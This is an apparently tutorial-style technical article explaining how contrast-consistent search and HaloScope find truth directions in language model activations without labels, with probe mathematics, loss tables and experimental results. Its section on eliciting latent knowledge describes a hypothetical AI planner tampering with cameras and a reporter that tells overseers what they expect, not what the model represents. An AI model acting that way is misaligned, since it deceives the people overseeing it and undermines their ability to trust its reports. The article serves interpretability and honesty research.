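# Finding truth directions in language model activations without labels: contrast-consistent search and HaloScope compared

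## Truth directions, probes and the reason to avoid labels

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, along which true and false inputs separate. Researchers usually look for one by training a small classifier on the model's activations for statements that people have labelled true or false. Two methods try to avoid these labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses pairs of opposite answers to the same question. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) introduced a method that uses a mixed pool of right and wrong answers generated by the model. Both methods still need some labels, though far fewer than an ordinary classifier, and both can find a direction that has little to do with truth.

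### Activations and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation or hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per token at each layer. One token therefore yields a table of 29 rows and 2,048 columns, where the extra row is the input to the first layer. Each row is a point in a space with 2,048 axes, which obeys the same geometry as points on paper.

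Most of this work reads the activation at the last token. In models that generate text, a token's activation can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole input. The papers differ in what that input contains. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, read at the end of a statement. Du and colleagues put the question before the model's answer and read at the end of the answer. Kazei reads at the end of the prompt, before the model generates anything.

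The choice of layer also affects accuracy. Burns and colleagues use the last layer by default, for simplicity, but earlier layers often give better results. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), accuracy at telling true statements from false ones peaked in the middle layers for every model. Du and colleagues suggest that the early layers are still gathering context, while the final layers help choose the next token.

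A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations while the model itself stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and squashes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. The weights define a direction in activation space. Moving an activation along $w$ raises the probability, and moving it at right angles to $w$ leaves the probability unchanged. If the probe separates true from false inputs well, $w$ is a truth direction.

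A linear probe with more weights than training examples can reproduce practically any labelling of them, even a random one. Kazei, for example, has 784 questions and 2,048 numbers for each. Only the probe's score on examples it did not see in training is therefore meaningful. Researchers also limit how closely the probe can fit its training data. Kazei compresses the 2,048 numbers to 16 before training, and Sturgeon and colleagues, who have 800 true and 800 false statements, penalise large weights.

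The supervised ceiling is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on the same activations. The CCS and HaloScope papers both compare their methods with it. The name "ceiling" is partly a convention, since a labelled probe with few examples can fit badly and another method can beat it. The ceiling is more useful for checking whether the activations contain anything for an unlabelled method to find. Burns and colleagues state that CCS requires a high ceiling, which in turn requires that the model can judge the input and does so while processing it.

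### Principal components and singular vectors

Training a probe usually requires labels, but finding the principal components of a set of activations does not, because they depend only on how the activations are distributed.

If a model had only two numbers per activation, each activation would be a point on a plane. Four such points might be (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their average is the origin; if it weren't, we would first subtract it from each point. A point's projection onto a line is the foot of the perpendicular from the point to the line. The first principal component is the line through the origin that gives the largest sum of squared distances from the origin to the projections. The horizontal axis gives a sum of 10. The rising diagonal gives 16, the maximum, because the first two points lie on it at a squared distance of 8 each and the other two project onto the origin.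 The second component is the falling diagonal, which is perpendicular to the first and gives a sum of 4.

Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factorise a table of numbers, finds the same directions. If the table holds the centred activations, one row per example, its right singular vectors are the principal components and its singular values are the square roots of the sums above, here 4 and 2. Du and colleagues also give an equivalent description, in which the top singular vector marks the line that passes closest to the dots. By Pythagoras' theorem, each dot's squared distance from the origin is its squared distance along the line plus its squared distance from the line. That total is fixed for each dot, so the line that maximises the sum of the first part over all dots also minimises the sum of the second.

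This computation uses no information about truth. Suppose the two outer dots differ in sentence length and the two inner ones differ in truth. The top component is then sentence length, because it accounts for 80% of the variation. The share of variation that a feature accounts for is its salience, and any method that relies on top components depends on truth being salient. Even when the line does separate true from false, the computation doesn't determine which end is which.

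### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples a classifier gets right at some cut-off, usually a probability of one half. It depends heavily on the mix of examples. Kazei tested whether a probe could tell 147 refusals (replies where the model declines to answer) from 402 wrong answers. A classifier that always guessed "wrong answer" would score 73.2% on that set.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It needs no cut-off and does not reward guessing the more common class. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%. An AUROC of 20% would mean that the detector ranks quite well but in reverse order. Burns and colleagues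 report accuracy and Du and colleagues report AUROC, so the main results of the two papers are not directly comparable.

### Three things a truth signal can mean

A given statement is true or false regardless of what any model computes about it. For example, "22 + 59 = 237" is false. An experimenter supplies the statement and marks the probe right or wrong by comparing its output with the answer in a dataset.

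What a model takes to be true can differ from what is true, because the model can absorb misconceptions from its training text. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define a truthful answer as one that matches the world, and an honest answer as one that reports whatever is most probable according to the system's own picture of the world. They prove that the two coincide for a system that is capable enough and well enough placed to guess correctly. The two can differ for a system that doesn't meet these conditions. A model may also have no view on a statement, so *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a class for statements that are neither true nor false as far as the model knows.

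A model's output can also differ from what the model represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and the model adopted the character in 98% of identity checks. Yet the training raised the probe scores of false beliefs from the character's era by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. This suggests that the model played a part without changing what it represents as true, although Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probe may track something related, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text. This uncertainty is hard to avoid because nobody can look up what a model represents as true. Experimenters instead score probes against the facts and hope that the model's representations mostly match those facts.

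Another target is the correctness of an answer the model has just generated. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the usual task as predicting, from a question and the model's answer, whether the answer is a hallucination. In the experiments relevant here, an answer counts as a hallucination if a judge or similarity measure finds that it doesn't match the reference answer. Kazei calls correctness "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent", and the measurements suggest that models differ in how strongly they represent it. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, a labelled probe on Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness about 25 percentage points better than the best predictor working from the question alone. On Qwen3-1.7B, the margin was about 4 points.

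A correctness detector can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the answer. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a labelled probe on Llama-3.1-8B separated questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 95%, before the model had generated any tokens, so familiarity with the question can account for much of a detector's performance. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer text did at least as well as probes on hidden states.

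Burns and colleagues built CCS to classify statements as true or false and to recover what a model internally represents as true, which may differ from its output. They measure success against the labels of standard datasets. Du and colleagues built HaloScope to judge whether a model's own answers are correct.

### Why do without labels

Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human text picks up human errors, and that a model trained on human ratings can pick up errors the raters miss. Labels for a probe come from the same people and carry the same errors. Some questions have no labels because nobody can judge the answer.

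The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an extreme case of this difficulty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally while the footage hides it, and the problem is to get the model to report it. Training it on questions that people can answer may not lead to honest answers on the rest, because a reporter that translates what the model represents fits such training no better than one that works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the second kind a "human simulator". ARC suspects that better data alone will not exclude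 it, so a solution probably has to use the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of this worry. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that is capable enough ends up reproducing the evaluator's judgements. This can happen even when the training feedback is faultless, if the evaluator errs elsewhere. Their theorems concern systems that learn from feedback on their answers, which is similar to, but not the same as, training a probe on a fixed model. If labellers err consistently, the direction that best fits their labels may well represent what a labeller would say. Training without labels removes this reason for a probe to find that direction, but a model that represents human opinion still has the direction in its activations, and an unsupervised search could still find it. ELK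 requires a method that works in the worst case, while Burns and colleagues set themselves the easier task of making progress on the models they had.

Du and colleagues avoid labels for the more practical reason that they are expensive. Annotators would have to check large numbers of generated answers, and keep checking as models change. Avoiding labels saves little money when a set of 1,600 labelled statements can be reused for any number of models. Generated answers differ for every model, but a program can compare them with a reference answer where one exists. Labelling is most expensive for open-ended questions from users, for which nobody has written a reference answer.

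The alternative is to collect labels. Du and colleagues cite 2023 work by Azaria and Mitchell and by Li and colleagues that used labelled data to extract truthful directions from activations. Such supervised probes do very well on data similar to their training data. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports an AUROC between 90% and 100% on held-out examples, using a single middle layer. But *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that truthfulness signals generalise poorly from one dataset to another, so labels do not produce a general truth detector either.

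### The two methods in outline

CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair by completing it once with "Yes" and once with "No", so that exactly one completion is right. It takes the model's activation for each completion and subtracts the average activation for all completions with the same answer, so that the answer word no longer splits the data into two clusters. It then fits a probe that gives the two completions in each pair confident probabilities that sum to one, on the reasoning that truth has this property and few other features do.

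HaloScope starts with a pool of model-generated answers, an unknown share of which are hallucinated. It finds the top singular vectors of the pool's activations and gives each answer a membership score based on how far it lies from the centre along those vectors. The method assumes that hallucinated answers lie farther out than truthful ones, so it treats answers that score above a cut-off as hallucinated and the rest as truthful. It then trains a small classifier on these guessed labels.

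## How to run contrast-consistent search

CCS uses a set of yes-no questions and access to a model's activations to train a linear probe that predicts the answers to further questions of the same form. Burns and colleagues described the procedure in 2022, and later users have mostly changed only its details.

### Writing the contrast pairs

A contrast pair about a film review might consist of the question "Is the sentiment of 'I loved this movie.' positive or negative?" answered once with "positive" and once with "negative". Any two answers will do as long as exactly one is right. A statement and its negation also work. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) gives the example of "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green".

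Questions with more than two possible answers need an extra step. AG News, a dataset of news articles, has four topics. For each article Burns and colleagues pick one wrong topic at random, list it with the right topic as choice 1 and choice 2 in random order, and end the two texts with "choice 1" and "choice 2". If the right topic always came first, a direction for truth and a direction for the words "choice 1" would be impossible to tell apart. (Picking a wrong topic means knowing the right one, so this step does use labels.)

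Models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so Burns and colleagues use about nine templates per dataset and train on all of a dataset's templates together.

### Recording the activations

The researcher runs the model on both texts and saves the activation at the last token of each. In a left-to-right model, the two texts have identical activations until the answer, so the difference CCS relies on exists only from the answer onwards.

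Encoder-decoder models process the input with one network and generate the output with another, so activations can be taken from either. If the answer goes only into the decoder, the encoder's activations are the same for both halves of the pair. Burns and colleagues therefore give the encoder both the question and the answer when they use its activations. They try both networks and keep the one that generally gives the lower training loss, which they can do without labels.

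The original CCS method reads the last layer by default, which is risky for models trained only to predict the next token. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, added short phrases after the answer in prompts for GPT-J, a 28-layer model of this kind. A full stop made no difference, but "That's right!" made CCS much less accurate at the last layer. Reading eight layers earlier gave better results. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer keeps mainly information useful for predicting the next token, which after "That's right!" has little to do with whether the answer was correct. Intermediate layers are therefore a safer choice for GPT-type models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes CCS, also differs from the original method by averaging the activations over all the tokens of the answer by default.

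### Subtracting the mean of each half

The two texts in a pair differ in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. CCS is meant to find the difference in truth, but the difference in wording is usually easy to find too. A probe that detected only the final word could fit the training objective perfectly by assigning a probability of 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text, since each pair's probabilities would be confident and sum to one. That probe would answer "Yes" to every question.

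A small example shows how normalisation removes this solution. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If "Yes" is right, the "Yes" and "No" texts have activations (5, 1) and (−5, −1). If "No" is right, they have (5, −1) and (−5, 1). If there are equally many questions of each kind, the "Yes" texts average (5, 0) and the "No" texts average (−5, 0). Subtracting the "Yes" average from the "Yes" texts and the "No" average from the "No" texts turns the first pair into (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the second into (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the activations now differ only in the number that tracks truth. Subtracting a single average over all the texts would change nothing, because that average is (0, 0).

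Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations, which they compute separately for each prompt template. In the first version of their paper, they call this step "important for CCS to work at all". They also rescale the activations, which matters less, and the two versions of the paper do it differently.

Subtracting averages may not remove the answer word completely. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, imagines a feature that is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", except in a small share of cases where the values are swapped. If that share is 1%, the "Yes" texts average 0.98, so subtraction leaves 0.02 for nearly all of them and −0.02 for nearly all of the "No" texts. The sign still reveals the answer word, and a probe with large enough weights could use it. Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work without finding features like this one.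 That is reasonable evidence for the datasets tested, where such a probe would have scored close to 50%, but it doesn't guarantee the same result on a new dataset.

### The two losses

Write $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the normalised activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts. The probe is linear, as before, and applies the same weights $\theta$ and constant $b$ to both:

$$p^+ = \sigma(\theta \cdot x^+ + b), \qquad p^- = \sigma(\theta \cdot x^- + b)$$

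Here $p^+$ is the probability that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ the probability that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make two quantities small. The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities sum to one:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2$$

The confidence loss is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

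The full loss adds the two and averages over all $n$ pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_{\text{consistency}}^{(i)} + L_{\text{confidence}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Suppose the probe gives $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$. The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the total is 0.05. The table compares this pair with some extreme cases. Its last column uses a corrected confidence loss, explained below.

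| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Total, symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither loss is enough alone, because a useless probe can minimize it. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a consistency loss of zero, and one that outputs 0 for everything has a confidence loss of zero. Adding the losses rules out both probes. The last two rows have a total loss of zero, so a probe that gets every question right and one that gets every question wrong can fit equally well. The researcher has to find out by other means which end of the direction corresponds to true.

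The rows for (0, 0) and (1, 1) reveal a flaw. Calling both answers false is exactly as contradictory as calling both true, but the second costs twice as much. The reason is that the confidence loss looks only for probabilities near 0 and ignores probabilities near 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that this pushes probabilities downwards. If a probe has to output the same number $p$ for every text, its loss is $p^2 + (2p - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.4$, where one would expect 0.5. They see no reason to want this bias, so they replace the confidence loss with a symmetric one:

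$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-\}^2$$

This confidence loss is zero when either probability is 0 or 1. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) now both have a total loss of 1, and a constant output of 0.6 has the same total loss as a constant output of 0.4. In the worked pair, the smallest of the four numbers is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so the confidence loss falls to 0.01 and the total to 0.02. Schouten and Bloem also use the symmetric version, and it is the better default for anyone starting from scratch.

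### Fitting the probe and making predictions

Burns and colleagues start from a random $\theta$ of length 1 and reduce the loss with AdamW, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for 1,000 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.01. They fit ten probes this way, each from a different random start, and keep the one with the lowest loss. Fitting is fast because the probe is small.

Restarts matter because CCS can find very different probes from different starting points. Schouten and Bloem fitted CCS 30 times on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. On statements about which country a city is in, every run reached 99% accuracy when they read the activation at the answer. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, with a median of 86%. A single run on SNLI could have suggested that the method works well or that it fails entirely.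 Farquhar and colleagues ran 50 starts and reported all of them to see how robust the method is. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss is sensible for someone who needs one probe and has no labels, but it helps only if low loss goes with high accuracy.

To answer a question, the researcher averages the two estimates that "Yes" is right, one from each text:

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right]$$

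The worked pair gives $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$, so the answer is "Yes", provided that high values mean true. The average exceeds one half exactly when $p^+ > p^-$. Because the sigmoid is increasing, this is equivalent to $\theta \cdot (x^+ - x^-) > 0$. The constant $b$ cancels, so the answer depends only on how the two activations differ along $\theta$. This is why the downward bias distorts the probabilities more than the answers. It also explains why CRC-TPC, a simpler method that takes the top principal component of these differences, can give similar results.

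A probe can give right answers while violating the constraints that CCS trained it to satisfy. If $p^+ = 0.99$ and $p^- = 0.90$, the probe assigns high probability to two opposite answers and has a loss of about 1.6, yet the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ is 0.545, so the answer is "Yes". Roger found that this often happens on questions outside the training set. The loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe would get by outputting 0.4 every time, even though accuracy stayed high. Roger concluded that the probes had badly overfitted and recommended more data or a stronger penalty on large weights. One of the CCS authors replied that the split between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method, since one can always train on the questions one wants answered. That is a fair defence of the answers, but there are still no good grounds for reading a CCS output of 0.95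 as a 95% chance of being right, and Burns and colleagues list calibration as unfinished work.

Roger warned that both original code releases contained major bugs. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a maintained package with the original method and a revised one. The revised method uses a faster optimiser and learns an extra scaling step to deal with the unknown sign. The package also trains supervised probes for comparison. It runs VINC, an extension of CRC-TPC, by default, so a user who wants CCS has to select it.

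### The 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all small and old by current standards. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 are encoder-decoder models, GPT-J generates text from left to right, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa only encode text. The ten datasets covered sentiment, news and encyclopaedia topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. The researchers drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 for COPA, a small dataset about causes and effects), balanced so that each answer was right equally often, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing.

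Burns and colleagues mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often assign a higher probability to one answer regardless of the question, so they also calibrated this baseline by moving the cut-off until each answer was chosen half the time. As a supervised upper bound, they used logistic regression to fit a linear probe to the activations of both texts in each contrast pair.

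| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The averages exclude T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by 4 points on average, about a quarter of the distance to the ceiling. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at no more than 0.8 points, so the gap is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. The choice of models is a bigger concern, because T5 gained 12.7 points while the other four models gained under 2 on average. The accuracy of CCS also varied less between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for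 calibrated zero-shot.

How impressive 71% is depends on the baseline. Huben suggests that a better prompt, such as one telling the model that it answers factual questions correctly, might have raised the zero-shot score. Roger raises a more basic problem with taking 50% as the score of a useless probe. Burns and colleagues score each probe with whichever sign gives the higher accuracy, so even a random probe never scores below 50%. Roger measured untrained probes with random weights, and on some easy datasets they averaged 75%. The CCS author replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points seem right to me as far as the numbers go, and both are reasons to report the score of untrained probes next to that of CCS.

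### Transfer, layers and sample size

A probe could score well by picking up some quirk of one dataset, such as which answer word tends to be right. To test for this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other. On most datasets, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the dataset itself, even when the answer words changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative". Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly above the 71.2% average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They speculate that easy tasks like classifying these reviews produce a sharper difference between right and wrong answers in the activations. Roger confirmed that one probe trained on many datasets at once loses little accuracy.

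A separate quirk in each dataset is unlikely to explain these results, but a feature other than truth could explain them if all the datasets share it. Transferring a probe to a new task also requires a batch of contrast pairs from that task, even to answer one question, because Burns and colleagues normalised the activations separately for each dataset.

Two tests checked whether CCS merely recovers the answer the model was about to give. If it did, it should work best on the last layer, which is closest to the output, but in T5 and UnifiedQA it worked better on middle layers. The second test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. Burns and colleagues put the answer word near the start of the prompt and the Amazon review after it, so that the model's output at the final token should contain little information about the answer. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while a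 zero-shot method adapted to this setting reached 71.6%. This is good evidence that CCS can use information that is not available in the output, at least for sentiment, the easiest of the tasks.

CCS also needs little data. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, drawing 32 samples of each size. It often did well with few pairs and sometimes with only one, though results varied widely between datasets. They used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which takes labels to identify. If the means used for normalization had come from a single pair, subtracting them would have left only zeros, so they presumably came from more text. Roger's random probes also show that a high score need not reflect much learning.

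### The misleading-prefix test

Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS still works when a model's output is false by putting questions with absurd answers before each prompt. One answer was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and another was that telescopes work by emitting beams from the eye. They hoped that the model would copy the pattern and answer incorrectly while its activations still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

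For UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. For the other five models, zero-shot accuracy fell by less than 3 points or rose. Huben observes that the test therefore provides little evidence about whether CCS is robust in those models, because it hardly disrupted them.

Burns and colleagues also report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the drop may have come from the prompt's unusual format rather than its falsehoods. They do offer some evidence of imitation. On film reviews, UnifiedQA's most probable outputs were "positive" and "negative" without the misleading prefix, but with it many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. But a correct prefix could also lead a model to copy the form of earlier answers, so this doesn't show that UnifiedQA represented one answer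 as true while giving another.

The result also depends on where the activations are read. The figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder. In its decoder, which produces the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as for zero-shot prompting. This suggests that a disturbance to a model's output can leave earlier activations usable.

### What the model has to be doing

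CCS works only if the model can judge whether an input is true and does so while processing it. A model may meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might be able to check a sum when asked, yet compute nothing about whether the sum is correct when it appears in passing in a story. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when these conditions hold. High accuracy from a supervised probe suggests that both do, but low accuracy does not show which one failed, and the check requires labels.

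CCS can fail even when a linear probe trained with labels succeeds on the same activations. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, CCS stayed near chance on topic classification with T5, while logistic regression solved the task. Roger's added phrases hurt CCS in GPT-J's last layer but did not affect logistic regression.

The 2022 experiments also covered only questions with clear-cut answers, and none of the models was deliberately lying. Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable test for deception at the time. They proposed lie detection as a future stress test and warned that CCS might need changes to ensure it recovers whether an input is true rather than what the model says about it.

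## What the contrast-consistent objective selects

Most of the accuracy of contrast-consistent search (CCS) comes from its contrast pairs, and on average its loss adds little. The main evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who kept the pairs and replaced the loss with simpler ones. The loss still matters for some datasets and tokens. Later work has explained what it does and how to get similar results without random restarts.

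### Keeping the pairs and changing the loss

The simplest replacement is CRC-TPC, short for contrastive representation clustering by top principal component. It takes the same normalised activations as CCS and computes the difference $x^+ - x^-$ for each question. It then finds the top principal component of these differences and splits the questions into two groups by the sign of their projection onto it. CRC-TPC needs no training, but as with CCS, the researcher still has to work out which group means "Yes".

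Burns and colleagues saw a drawback in relying on variance, because a network could double its activations along some direction and halve them again in the next layer, which would change the variance but not the network's behaviour. They therefore also tried bimodal salience search (CRC-BSS), which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters on either side of zero. It minimises the sum of the variances below and above zero, divided by the variance of all the differences. Two tight clusters score near 0, while an even spread from −1 to 1 scores 0.5. Rescaling the differences along a direction doesn't change the score, because the scale factor cancels in the ratio.

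| Model | CCS (%) | CRC-TPC (%) | CRC-BSS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 |
| Mean without T0 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |

CRC-TPC scores 1.1 points lower than CCS on average, but still beats calibrated zero-shot prompting by 2.9 points, compared with 4 for CCS. The gap between CRC-TPC and CCS varies widely by model. CRC-TPC does better than CCS on RoBERTa but 12 points worse on T0. An earlier version of the paper gave CRC-TPC an average of 69.2%, and some commentary still quotes the larger gap based on that figure.

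The pairs help because both texts contain the same question. Its subject, length and style affect both activations in much the same way, so these effects largely cancel in the subtraction. The remaining difference depends on the answer, and in large part on whether it is true. This information about truth spans more than one direction. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger reports more than 20 mutually orthogonal probes with accuracies similar to the CCS probe's.

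### How CRC-TPC already uses consistency

It may seem odd that CRC-TPC works at all, since it contains no rule about statements and their negations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, showed in a 2024 post that the rule is there implicitly. Let $a = w \cdot x^+$ and $b = w \cdot x^-$ be the positions of a pair's two activations along a unit vector $w$. CRC-TPC picks the $w$ that makes the average of $(a-b)^2$ as large as possible, and

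$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab.$$

CRC-TPC adds two terms with equal weight. The term $a^2 + b^2$ is large when the activations lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The term $-2ab$ is large when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency.

A high value on one part of the score can make up for a low value on the other. A pair at 1 and −1 is perfectly consistent and scores 4, but a pair at 3 and 1 also scores 4, even though both texts fall on the same side of zero. A feature that varies a lot can therefore become the top component without distinguishing a statement from its negation.

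### What each term of the CCS loss does

The usual explanation for the confidence loss in CCS is that it rules out a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem tested this by removing the confidence loss and the consistency loss one at a time, using Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS is reliable.

| Dataset | CCS (%) | Confidence only (%) | Consistency only (%) | Consistency only, with both fixes (%) |
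|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

The last column tests the usual explanation, that the confidence loss only stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. A linear probe without a constant term can do this in two ways. Its weights can all be zero, or they can point in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Such a direction always exists when there are fewer activations than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem blocked the first way by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1, and the second by removing the directions with no variation. Accuracy stayed low, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent this output.

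Their explanation is that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. For the probe to give probabilities near 0 or 1, $\theta \cdot x$ must be far from zero. If the length of $\theta$ is fixed, that is possible only along directions in which the activations vary widely. They checked this on IMDB by measuring how much of each learned vector lay within the first few principal components of the activations. Vectors trained on consistency alone lay almost entirely outside these components. Vectors trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Vectors from ordinary CCS fell in between.

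High variance helps because consistency means little when activations barely vary along a direction. If every activation lies within 0.01 of zero along that direction, every probability is close to 0.5 and every pair sums to roughly one, so the consistency loss is tiny whatever the direction represents.

Probes trained with labels have a related problem. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. Ordinary least squares weights each principal direction by its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a chance correlation in a low-variance direction gets a huge weight. The least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, with an error of 0.067, compared with 0.251 for a probe penalised for large weights. But when they replaced one person's value along the least-squares probe's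 direction with another's, the model's predicted decade of birth barely changed. The same swap along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved the prediction's error relative to the other person's decade. A good fit in a low-variance direction is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

### Relative consistency as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem conclude that the right target is relative contrast consistency, which means that the sum $a + b$ is small compared with $a$ and $b$. They measure this both as a difference and as a ratio.

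For the difference, add up $(a+b)^2$ over all pairs and subtract the total of $a^2 + b^2$. Since $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$, only the total of $2ab$ is left. Let $X_+$ be the table of normalised "Yes" activations, with one row per pair, and $X_-$ the matching table of "No" activations. Then

$$\sum_i 2a_i b_i = w^\top K w, \qquad K = X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+ .$$

The matrix $K$ holds the cross-terms between the two halves of the data. The best $w$ is the unit vector that makes $w^\top K w$ as negative as possible. Because $K$ is symmetric, this is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Schouten and Bloem call this method difference-relative contrast (DRC). Standard software finds the eigenvector in one step, with no starting point to choose.

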